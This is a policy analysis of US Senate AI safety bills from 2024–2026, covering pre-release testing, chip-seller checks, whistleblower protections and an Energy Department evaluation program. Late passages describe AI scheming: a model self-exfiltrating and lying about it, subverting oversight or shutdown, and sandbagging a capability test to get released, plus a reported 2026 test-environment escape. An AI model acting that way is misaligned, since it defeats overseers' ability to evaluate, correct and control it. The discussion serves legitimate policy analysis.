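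The bill also does not expressly stop a company from releasing its model during the review. The Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, possibly including a waiting period, but the bill does not require one. A later prohibition could probably still make the company cut off access to a model it ran on its own servers, but would come too late if the company had already published the weights.

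The bill requires an evaluation only before a developer deploys a model, and it defines "deploy" as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally indefinitely without evaluating it. MIRI had asked for evaluations during development too.

### The baseline risk test

The government's test would have to measure whether a model increases CBRN and cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create one of these threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model." A model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library would therefore add little risk under this test, even if its answers look alarming.

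Suppose a company has built a model called M, and the office measures biological risk with a trial. The bill leaves the method to the Under Secretary, and the numbers here are invented. The office finds 100 people with some training in biology and gives them access to the internet and ordinary AI tools. It asks them to plan how to make a harmless virus that is about as hard to produce as a dangerous one. Ten succeed, so the baseline is 10%. The company then runs the same trial with 100 similar people who can also use M with its safeguards turned off. Forty succeed, so M has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points.

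This result would not automatically keep M off the market, because the Under Secretary would still have to decide whether the company had sufficiently reduced the risk. The company repeats the trial with the safeguards on, and 12 people succeed. In groups of this size, the difference between 10 and 12 could easily be due to chance. The company would have a good case for offering M through its website, where it controls the safeguards. Its case for publishing the weights would be much worse, because anyone who downloaded M could remove its safety training, so the 40% result is the relevant one for an open release.

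The comparison resembles RAND's experiment on biological attacks, which Alstott had described to Hassan in September 2023. Hassan later co-sponsored the bill, so the idea may have come from the hearing. But a drafter could have read RAND's published results without knowing about that exchange, so this is a thematic match.

The senators had their own reason to want such a test. In their April 2024 letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), they conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online. They thought the risk became clearer when one tool gathered this information and let non-experts get it through simple prompts. A baseline test could check whether each new model added to the danger in this way. It would also have addressed Murdick's doubt that chatbots added much to the biological danger, since a model that added little would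 pass.

The definition leaves some difficult choices to the Under Secretary. It refers to "a person" without specifying how much the person knows. A good model might help a student a lot because the student starts from a low baseline, but it might teach an experienced virologist almost nothing. The office could have set several baselines, but it would then have had to decide which mattered most.

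The baseline excludes covered frontier models, so a company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival already sold an equally dangerous one. But it includes AI models below the compute threshold, so it would also rise as those models improved and people could do more without a frontier model. Each new frontier model might then add little to the risk while the total risk kept growing. The bill was meant to regulate the most powerful models, and this test would do little about a danger that had already spread to weaker ones.

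MIRI pointed out that nobody had a scientific way to tell whether testers had found the full range of a model's abilities. If the trial participants in the example had been bad at writing prompts, fewer than 40 might have succeeded, and M would have looked safer than it was. A company testing its own model also has a reason not to look too hard for better prompts.

### The office, chip sellers and penalties

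The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would appoint the Under Secretary, who would need the Senate's approval and a background in national security. Eight departments and agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

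The office could hire and pay up to 50 of its staff outside the normal civil service rules, which would help it compete with AI companies. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate law.

NIST, which Amodei had suggested as the overseer of testing, would have a supporting role and no power to block a model. It would help write the standards and design the evaluation. Its AI Safety Institute could offer developers and the new office technical help and advice on reducing risks.

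When the framework came out, Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, objected to giving Commerce or NIST the job. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, he said neither was set up as an oversight agency and both would need new authority from Congress. The bill would have supplied that authority. Reese preferred the Homeland Security office that already dealt with weapons of mass destruction. He also worried that a new agency would add a layer of approval for AI used by the military and the intelligence services. The bill has no general exemption for them, although its review applies only when a developer provides a model to someone outside the company.

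The bill would require companies that sell advanced AI chips or rent out cloud computing to check their foreign customers. They would have to record each customer's name and true owners, where the customer would use the product and, where relevant, an internet address. They would also have to identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. The checks would apply only to "foreign persons", and the bill treats any company organized under American law as a US person, so a foreign buyer could apparently avoid the checks by setting up a company in Delaware.

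The bill would require owners of the largest data centers to report where the centers are and who owns them. Alstott had also wanted owners to secure the centers and check on their largest users, whether foreign or American.

Anyone who broke a rule under the bill could be fined up to $1,000,000 a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers who did not comply would face criminal as well as civil penalties. But the prison term of up to 10 years would apply only to a person who knowingly deployed a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited. A company that skipped the test and released its model without notice would risk the fine, but nobody would go to prison because there would be no prohibition to violate. At the maximum rate, the fine would reach $365 million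 after a year, which would ruin most startups, though the largest technology companies could pay it.

### From a license to a power to block

The bill shares many phrases with the framework, including most of the definition of a frontier model. But its rules differ from the framework's more than you would expect from the sponsors' description of the bill as "crafted based on" the framework.

| Subject | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill |
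|---|---|---|
| Release | Every covered model needs a license | A developer may release a model unless the Under Secretary prohibits it |
| Restricted release | License tiers, from vetted customers to open source | No tiers |
| Testing | An evaluation, without details of who runs it | The developer runs a test that the office designs |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No notice |
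| Chips and cloud computing | Sellers report large purchases or heavy use and vet customers | Sellers check foreign customers and report risky transactions |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Compute threshold | Regular reevaluation | Commerce recommends any changes to Congress at least every two years |

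The first change is the most important. A license system makes a company wait for government approval, while the bill would only require it to make sure that the government had not refused. The difference matters most if the office is short of staff, because a licensing office would then delay safe models along with dangerous ones, while a review office would let both through.

Licensing also puts the burden on the company to show that its model is safe enough, which Russell and Hartzog had both wanted. Under the bill, the company would supply the evidence, but the Under Secretary would have to find that the risks were "insufficiently mitigated" before stopping a release. The sponsors said this would "ensure a presumption of approval," a phrase that is not in the bill but fairly describes how it would work. Once the office decided to review a model, the process would differ less from licensing,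 since in both systems an official examines the evidence and can refuse.

Dropping the tiers made the Under Secretary's choice less flexible. Under the framework, the oversight body could have allowed M on the company's website but refused permission to publish its weights. The bill lets the Under Secretary prohibit deployment but does not mention conditional approval. The Under Secretary could use the explanation that accompanies a prohibition to tell the company that a more limited release would be acceptable, and the company could then ask for a second review, but reaching the same result this way would be slow.

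MIRI had also asked that the regulator be able to change the compute threshold quickly. The bill lets the Commerce Department recommend changes, but Congress would have to pass another law to make them. Legislators may prefer to keep control over which companies a law covers, but a threshold could remain in force long after it had stopped identifying the models they were worried about.

The senators did not explain in the December press release why they gave up on licensing. Moran said they had received feedback from the tech industry, government and others, and his colleagues had invited written comments until 17 May. IBM, which opposed licenses, argued that many outside developers examining an open model could find its dangers better than one company checking its own product, according to Roll Call.

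Opponents of regulation had been making a different argument since Altman first testified. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* warned that licenses would impose high compliance costs, hinder competition and help China catch up. The bill's sense of Congress similarly says that new requirements should not bar new entrants and that American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. But the senators' April letter contained nearly the same sentences alongside a proposal for licenses, so these worries alone do not explain the change.

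Politics had also changed after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November. In December, Romney said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress "and the incoming administration." In April, in a release from Senator Jack Reed's office, he had said AI came with enormous risks "to national security and our humanity at large." His December version of the sentence left out "our humanity at large." A weaker bill with "American Dominance" in its title may have seemed more likely to appeal to the new government. This is a guess, but it fits the timing and the change in language.

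### What remained of the testimony

Testing before release is the hearing recommendation that survives most clearly in the bill. Altman, Marcus, Amodei and Alstott had all recommended it in some form. The bill is closer to Amodei's version than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework was, because a bad result could stop a release. But Amodei wanted models to have to pass, whereas under the bill the Under Secretary "may" prohibit a model that poses insufficiently mitigated risks but does not have to. The compulsory red-teaming standards also bring back some of the focus on safety during training that Amodei and Alstott had asked for and the April framework had mostly left out. Inglesby had also asked Congress to require red-teaming, so the match is thematic and could have several sources.

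The bill also follows Amodei and Alstott in protecting stored models from theft. Its checks on chip sellers and cloud companies cover part of the supply chain that Amodei wanted to secure, though it adds no export bans. It does not address Chinese components, the part of the supply chain that interested Hawley.

The senators departed further from the witnesses on who should do the testing. Marcus, Altman, Alstott and MIRI had all wanted outsiders to check a company's models, but the senators proposed that companies run the tests themselves. The government would design the tests and could evaluate the results. MIRI had said that the oversight body could carry out the audits itself, and an active Under Secretary might have used the power to demand materials to do something similar. But the bill does not require anyone outside the company to test the model or read the results.

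The senators took a middle position between Montgomery and the witnesses who wanted a new agency. They proposed a new office inside an existing department, one possibility Allen had mentioned in September 2023. However, he had in mind a regulator for general-purpose AI, and this office would deal only with weapons and cyberattacks.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may not require" the evaluation to test for any risk except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A company could still test for bias or misinformation, but the office could not require it to. Amodei had thought that tests might cover both, and Montgomery had wanted companies to test higher-risk systems for bias. The bill also has nothing on Blumenthal's worry about jobs, which had entered his framework as a duty to report on AI's economic effects.

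The senators acknowledged these other dangers in their April letter, which listed disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and the future of work, and said the framework should supplement other proposals. Leaving these subjects out made it easier for senators of both parties to agree, much as Alstott had suggested. It also protected companies from the risk that the office might gradually extend its tests to political disputes about what chatbots should say.

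Loss of control is a harder case, because it can lead to the same disasters as misuse. The bill does not require a test of whether a model resists shutdown, deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, announced the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation and described the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment." That description overstates how well the bill covers misalignment. A test of hacking ability would reveal some of what a model could do against its operators' wishes, since the skills are the same whoever uses them, but not whether the model was likely to do it. The baseline is also a measure of what "a person" can do, which suggests the drafters had human attackers in mind.

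The bill would have required the office to study unforeseen challenges and new risks from advanced AI and report to Congress every two years, starting within three years of enactment. Those studies could have covered loss of control, but the Under Secretary could not have blocked a model because of it unless the model also posed one of the listed risks.

The bill omits several other proposals. It has no shutdown mechanism of the kind Russell wanted, and no power to recall a model found to be dangerous after release, which Amodei had supported. People harmed by AI would get no new right to sue. The public would not see the test results, and Congress would get only annual statistics on the reviews and their outcomes. The senators also did not add the screening of DNA orders that Alstott, Murdick and Inglesby had recommended.

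### Reactions and the end of the bill

Groups that wanted stricter rules for AI welcomed the bill even though it was weaker than the framework. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe said it would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." He liked that it paired a 90-day limit and a presumption of approval with stringent penalties. The burden on companies would have depended heavily on a test that nobody had designed yet. Trials with hundreds of people, like the one above, take time and money, and three months is a long delay for a company whose competitors are about to release their own models.

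Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress." In June 2024, before the bill was introduced, Roll Call had reported a general argument for acting early from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late, because AI improves and spreads faster than governments make policy. That reasoning supports a bill aimed at models that, according to its sponsors, did not exist yet.

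Most skeptics had spoken earlier, about the framework or licensing in general. Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro told PYMNTS in April that the threat at that point came mostly from phishing, deepfakes and misinformation. He opposed a completely hands-off approach, but thought the government should not hinder advances unless they posed a material threat to humanity or critical infrastructure. He warned that other countries were moving quickly with the same technology. The bill addressed part of his objection by covering only the most powerful models and the most serious harms. It could not remove the worry about competition, because any government review of a model risks delaying it.

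The bill had almost no chance of becoming law. According to Roll Call, the road map that Schumer's working group published in May 2024 mentioned existential risks only once and left legislation to the committees. The bill went to the Commerce Committee in the last days of the session. In a statement the next day, Green-Lowe conceded that it was too late for that Congress and called the bill a blueprint for 2025. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action except the bill's introduction. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025.

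Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day. His four co-sponsors stayed, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill in the 119th Congress. A 2025 resolution by Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has a similar title but does not revive the bill. The resolution, the U.S. Senate's *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, states the Senate's views on American dominance in AI, and a Senate resolution cannot create an office or a duty to test models.

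The political climate may be one reason the bill was not revived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a dramatic shift since 2023, with the federal government now worried about overregulation. Moran later turned to a narrower bill on reporting AI incidents. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he thought a reporting requirement might have a better chance as a separate bill.

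## What did former AI company insiders add in September 2024?

On 17 September 2024, three months before Romney's group introduced its bill, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and William Saunders worked on safety research there for three years. David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Margaret Mitchell as a former Google scientist, though by then she worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

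The four former insiders repeated much of what witnesses had asked for in 2023. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers, which had not been among the main proposals of Altman, Amodei or Smith. Eight months later, senators introduced a bill to provide that protection.

### Inside the companies

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she kept to incidents the press had already reported because she still had confidentiality obligations. She said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that was supposed to coordinate its work with OpenAI's. She also said that after she left, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people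 inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

Hawley then read Toner Altman's 2023 testimony that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before release. She said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but objected that such a promise leaves the company to decide how much testing is enough. A safety team might help design a product from the start or receive it two weeks before launch.

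Saunders (2024) said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, he also said that OpenAI often picked a release date first and then worked out how much safety work would fit. He thought human-level AI was plausible within three years and doubted that OpenAI would be ready.

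Harris and Mitchell explained why safety staff have little influence. An acquaintance at Facebook had told Harris that he never joined teams like Harris's because when they succeed, nothing happens, and that leaves their members nothing to show in a performance review. Mitchell said this lack of visible results slows promotion, so people who care about safety seldom become the leaders who could change a company. She added that companies can tell senators they have safety teams while leaving those teams out of important decisions.

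These accounts are limited because Toner, Saunders and Harris had all left their companies at least seven months earlier, and the senators had invited people they knew to be critical. But Hawley had a point when he said that these witnesses had less financial interest in sounding optimistic than the executives did. They also gave consistent descriptions of commercial pressure, although they had worked at different companies.

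### What the insiders wanted from Congress

Toner proposed six "building blocks": disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability. Her plan was milder than Altman's in 2023 because she did not ask for licenses for models, although she suggested that a federal authority could license auditors. She wanted the government to first learn what companies were doing and be ready to tighten its oversight later. Her plan would require developers to disclose how they used models internally, which the 2024 Romney bill did not require.

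Saunders asked for independent testing before and after release, with the results shared. He favored requirements that apply only once tests show a dangerous capability, similar to the capability-based threshold Altman had preferred. He also endorsed the oversight body and disclosure rules in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework.

Harris was the strongest supporter of the framework's licensing plan. He also wanted registration, liability, and hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content. He had seen lobbyists in California persuade legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may," which made a duty voluntary. Blumenthal told the panel he hoped to have the text of his own bill "very, very shortly," a year after he and Hawley had published their outline.

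Mitchell wanted federal research funding, better documentation of models, and an effort to foresee harms before a company starts building a system. She thought the law should set goals, such as privacy or fairness, that a company must show it has met, without dictating how developers work. A rule against inferring people's gender, for example, could prevent a company from checking whether its model discriminates by gender.

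Mitchell and Harris disagreed about models that anyone can download. Harris opposed any exemption for them, since nobody can recall them once they are released. Mitchell preferred degrees of openness, where users might have to identify themselves or complete some training before getting access. Harris also criticized Mitchell's employer for continuing to host versions of an image generator whose training data, according to Stanford researchers, had included child sexual abuse material. Mitchell said she had not known this.

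The main difference from 2023 was that the witnesses put less trust in information from the companies. Altman, Amodei and Smith had proposed standards that developers would have to meet. The insiders pointed out that a developer controls most of the evidence about whether it meets those standards. Auditors could check some of that evidence, and employees could be another source of information if they could safely talk to the government.

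### The dispute over exit agreements

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI asked every departing employee to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused would lose all their equity, and anyone who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* quotes the company as saying it had changed its departure process "to remove non-disparagement terms."

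On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements or threats to employees' equity to prevent criticism about risks;
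- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Saunders signed this letter and attached it to his testimony. The letter was addressed to companies, but at the hearing he asked Congress for legal protection for people who report a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society," even if nobody has broken a law, and for a contact in government who would understand their reports. Mitchell also wanted an agency that employees could call for advice, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff. Toner described an employee trying to guess whether a worry about AI was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission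 (SEC) to protect them.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. Blackburn, Hawley and three Democrats, Coons, Klobuchar and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, joined him. A House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), appeared the same day. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) named Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the House bill's prime sponsor.

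The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It covers any employer engaged in commerce, so a nurse who reports a hospital's use of AI could qualify, as could an engineer at OpenAI. Toner might not have qualified when she was on OpenAI's board, because the bill protects people who work for pay.

Three kinds of problem are reportable:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
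- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

The second of these is the most important change, because it covers dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an engineer had seen this coming and her managers had ignored her, it is unclear whether she could safely have told a government body under current law. The bill would protect her if she reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with the danger, even if she turned out to be wrong.

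California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a much higher bar. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which workers qualify.

The engineer could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. The bill does not protect reports to journalists or the public, though the open letter had called for protecting them when made as a last resort.

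If the company then fired, demoted or harassed her because of her report, she would complain to the Labor Department. Under the bill, which borrows the procedure for airline workers, she would have to show that her report contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. These standards matter because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and she disputes its explanation.

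If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the engineer could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. The bill allows years to bring a court case, but the airline procedure gives workers only 90 days to file the initial complaint. Since the complaint has to come first, an engineer who waited a year would apparently have lost her chance to sue.

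An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she had lost $300,000 in pay, she would receive $600,000 plus interest. The bill does not mention equity, which may be worth far more than a salary, though a court could include it in damages.

No contract could take away these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration first. A company that punished someone for a protected report therefore could not use a confidentiality agreement as a defense. But the bill does not ban such agreements. OpenAI could still have asked Kokotajlo to promise not to criticize it in the press. He might also have struggled to recover his equity under the bill, because the bill does not protect workers for refusing to sign an agreement.

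### Where the Act came from

The Act covers the same themes as the September 2024 testimony, but it has no findings and cites no hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release about Grassley's bill, mentions restrictive agreements, the June 2024 letter from employees and Grassley's own letter to OpenAI, but not the hearing or any of its witnesses.

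On 1 August 2024, nearly seven weeks before the hearing, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions from its agreements. He cited a whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC, the open letter and two *Washington Post* articles, and said he had been warning about restrictive agreements for over a decade. One of the articles described the rushed testing of GPT-4o, which Toner later used as an example. A week after his letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked a company whose exit terms match OpenAI's whether federal intervention was necessary, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

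| Part of the Act | Testimony in September 2024 | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting dangers that break no law | Saunders; Toner | Open letter; law protecting federal employees |
| Protection for reporting weak security | Saunders | Amodei and Alstott on stolen models |
| Rights that a contract cannot remove | Saunders on exit agreements | Open letter; Grassley's letter |
| Complaint to the Labor Department, then court | None | Law protecting airline workers |

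The AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of whistleblower laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear energy in 1978. A drafter who knew those laws and had read the open letter could have written most of the Act without the September 2024 hearing.

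The clause on security lapses is the one most likely to have come from the testimony. Neither the open letter nor Grassley's letter mentions the theft of models, while Saunders told senators under oath how easily he could have stolen one. But witnesses had warned about stolen models since 2023, so even this link is uncertain.

The hearing may have done more to recruit supporters for the Act. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn all took part and later sponsored it. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists seven sponsors, but not Blumenthal, who had asked the witnesses about whistleblowing.

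### Requests that the bills left out

Several of the insiders' requests appear in neither the Act nor the 2024 Romney bill:

- a government contact for AI employees who need advice (Saunders and Mitchell);
- information about whistleblowing for new staff (Mitchell);
- independent tests before and after release, with shared results (Saunders);
- federal licenses for auditors and disclosure of internal uses of models (Toner);
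- licensing and registration of AI companies and their systems (Harris);
- an assessment of foreseeable harms before development begins (Mitchell).

Liability proposals got further. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### The Act in 2026

The Act has not become law. Its last recorded action is its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In support of the bill, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy.

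In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They said the amendment added contractors, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists other amendments to the defense bill as "ordered to lie on the table," meaning senators could call them up later but had not adopted them. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. A bipartisan draft law, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections.

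Congress was already paying attention to AI when more insiders spoke out in September 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate it but thought the path might not be quick. Members had also introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, so the Act had competition. The new accounts may have strengthened the case for protecting whistleblowers, but there is no sign that they advanced the Act. It will lapse at the end of the 119th Congress unless it passes, either alone or as part of another bill.

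A different proposal could make whistleblower protection more useful. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were debating whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. If Congress created that duty, an employee who reported carelessness could be reporting a violation of federal law, and would no longer have to persuade a court that the danger was "substantial and specific." Toner had told the senators that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules."

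## What does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act take from the hearings?

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their frontier model bill on 29 September 2025, two years after they published their framework and a year after Blumenthal told the former insiders he hoped to have his text "very, very shortly." The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require AI companies to open their most powerful models to testing by the Energy Department, but would not require the models to pass.

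The bill cites no hearing, and neither sponsor credited a witness in the statements quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Comparing the texts is therefore the only way to look for links to testimony. Many of the witnesses' worries appear in the bill, but its wording most closely matches the 2024 Romney bill and a research paper on AI deception.

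### What a developer would have to do

The duties would apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A startup that substantially modified someone else's open model could count as a developer, though the bill does not define "substantially".

Each developer would have to participate in the Department of Energy's testing program and, on request, give the secretary whatever was needed to run it. That could include the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how the company trained it. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both.

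The fine for breaking any of these rules would be at least $1,000,000 a day, which was the maximum in the 2024 Romney bill. A small company that answered a request 30 days late would owe at least $30 million under the new bill, even if it had made an honest mistake. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause what the bill calls an "adverse AI incident." Their methods would have to be at least as good as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) they expected attackers to use. The red teams would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors." Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders and "blind" evaluations, presumably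 ones in which the testers do not know whose model they are testing. Each company would get a formal report on the risks found and the safety measures.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. If the department used all of its first 90 days, it would have 270 left to test models, analyze the results and write the plan. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

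The Act sets no starting date for developers' duties. Read literally, it requires a company to participate from the day of enactment in a program that might not exist for another three months. A court would probably not punish a company for failing to participate before the program exists, but a company about to release a model would want to know when its duties begin.

### Release without a passing grade

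Suppose a developer gives the department everything it asks for, and the testers find that the model tries to copy itself to an outside server and then lies about it. The department would describe this in its report and could recommend ways to contain the model. Because the developer had participated and supplied the materials, it could still release the model the next day.

The text does not clearly require the department to finish testing first, either. The program must "offer" testing, and the bill sets no waiting period. Reason magazine was therefore wrong to describe the bill as requiring "testing and approval." *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) more accurately describes the bill as requiring developers to submit information about their products before deploying them.

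The department would have some informal power over releases, though. It would decide which materials were necessary, and the bill gives companies no appeal. A developer that refused to hand over its weights could not release its model and would owe the daily fine, so an official worried by a test result could delay a release by asking for more materials. Coyle (2025) similarly argued in *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical facility security, that although the bill gives the department no regulatory authority, compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become an active one. A company could avoid much of this pressure by answering every request quickly.

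Two company heads had asked these same senators for something stricter. Amodei wanted to require models to pass safety tests before release. Altman had said much the same in May 2023, when Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. According to a transcript in Hygo News' *Samuel Altman CEO OpenAI ChatGPT on AI regulations Senate hearing*, he wanted specific tests "that a model has to pass before it can be deployed," with independent experts checking the results. The 2024 Romney bill would at least have let an official prohibit a release after a bad result.

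The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer in two other ways to what witnesses wanted than the Romney bill was. The government would run tests itself instead of reviewing a company's tests. A company would also have to join the program even if it kept a powerful model for internal use and never released it. Alstott had wanted assessments during training, and Toner had wanted developers to disclose how they used models internally.

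Toner's advice to learn first and tighten oversight later is also the nearest match for the bill's general approach. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for future regulation. Amodei's call for better measurement of risks also fits that purpose. Both links are thematic, and there was a political reason for this approach. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. A program that gathers evidence is easier to defend against that charge than a licensing agency.

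### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

The 2024 Romney bill dealt only with CBRN and cyber risks. The new bill puts loss of control first in its list of adverse incidents. It also lists scheming, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets," as well as attempts at any of these.

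The bill never mentions biological weapons, the subject of most of Amodei's spoken testimony. The department could test for them under the weaponization clause, but that clause concerns foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government. It fits a hostile state better than a lone amateur with a private grudge.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of seven things, such as pursuing goals its designers did not intend, changing its safety constraints without permission, or subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms." But the definition also covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming." A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would qualify. This matters little while testers only use the definition to decide what to look for. If Congress later copied it into a law that punished companies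 for loss of control, almost every company with an AI product would break that law daily.

Scheming means that an AI system deceives its human designers or operators, for example by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model would be scheming if it deliberately did badly on a test of hacking ability so that its developer would release it. Its results might look identical to those of a model that failed because it could not hack, which is one reason testers would want a model's weights and training records as well as its answers.

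The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence has three parts, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

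A system would only have to match human ability to meet the second part of the bill's definition of superintelligence. Most writers use the word for something far beyond human ability, so the bill's version would arrive earlier. The bill asks the department to help Congress judge whether such a system is likely and to propose ways of preventing or managing it, but does not ban it.

#### What the witnesses had said

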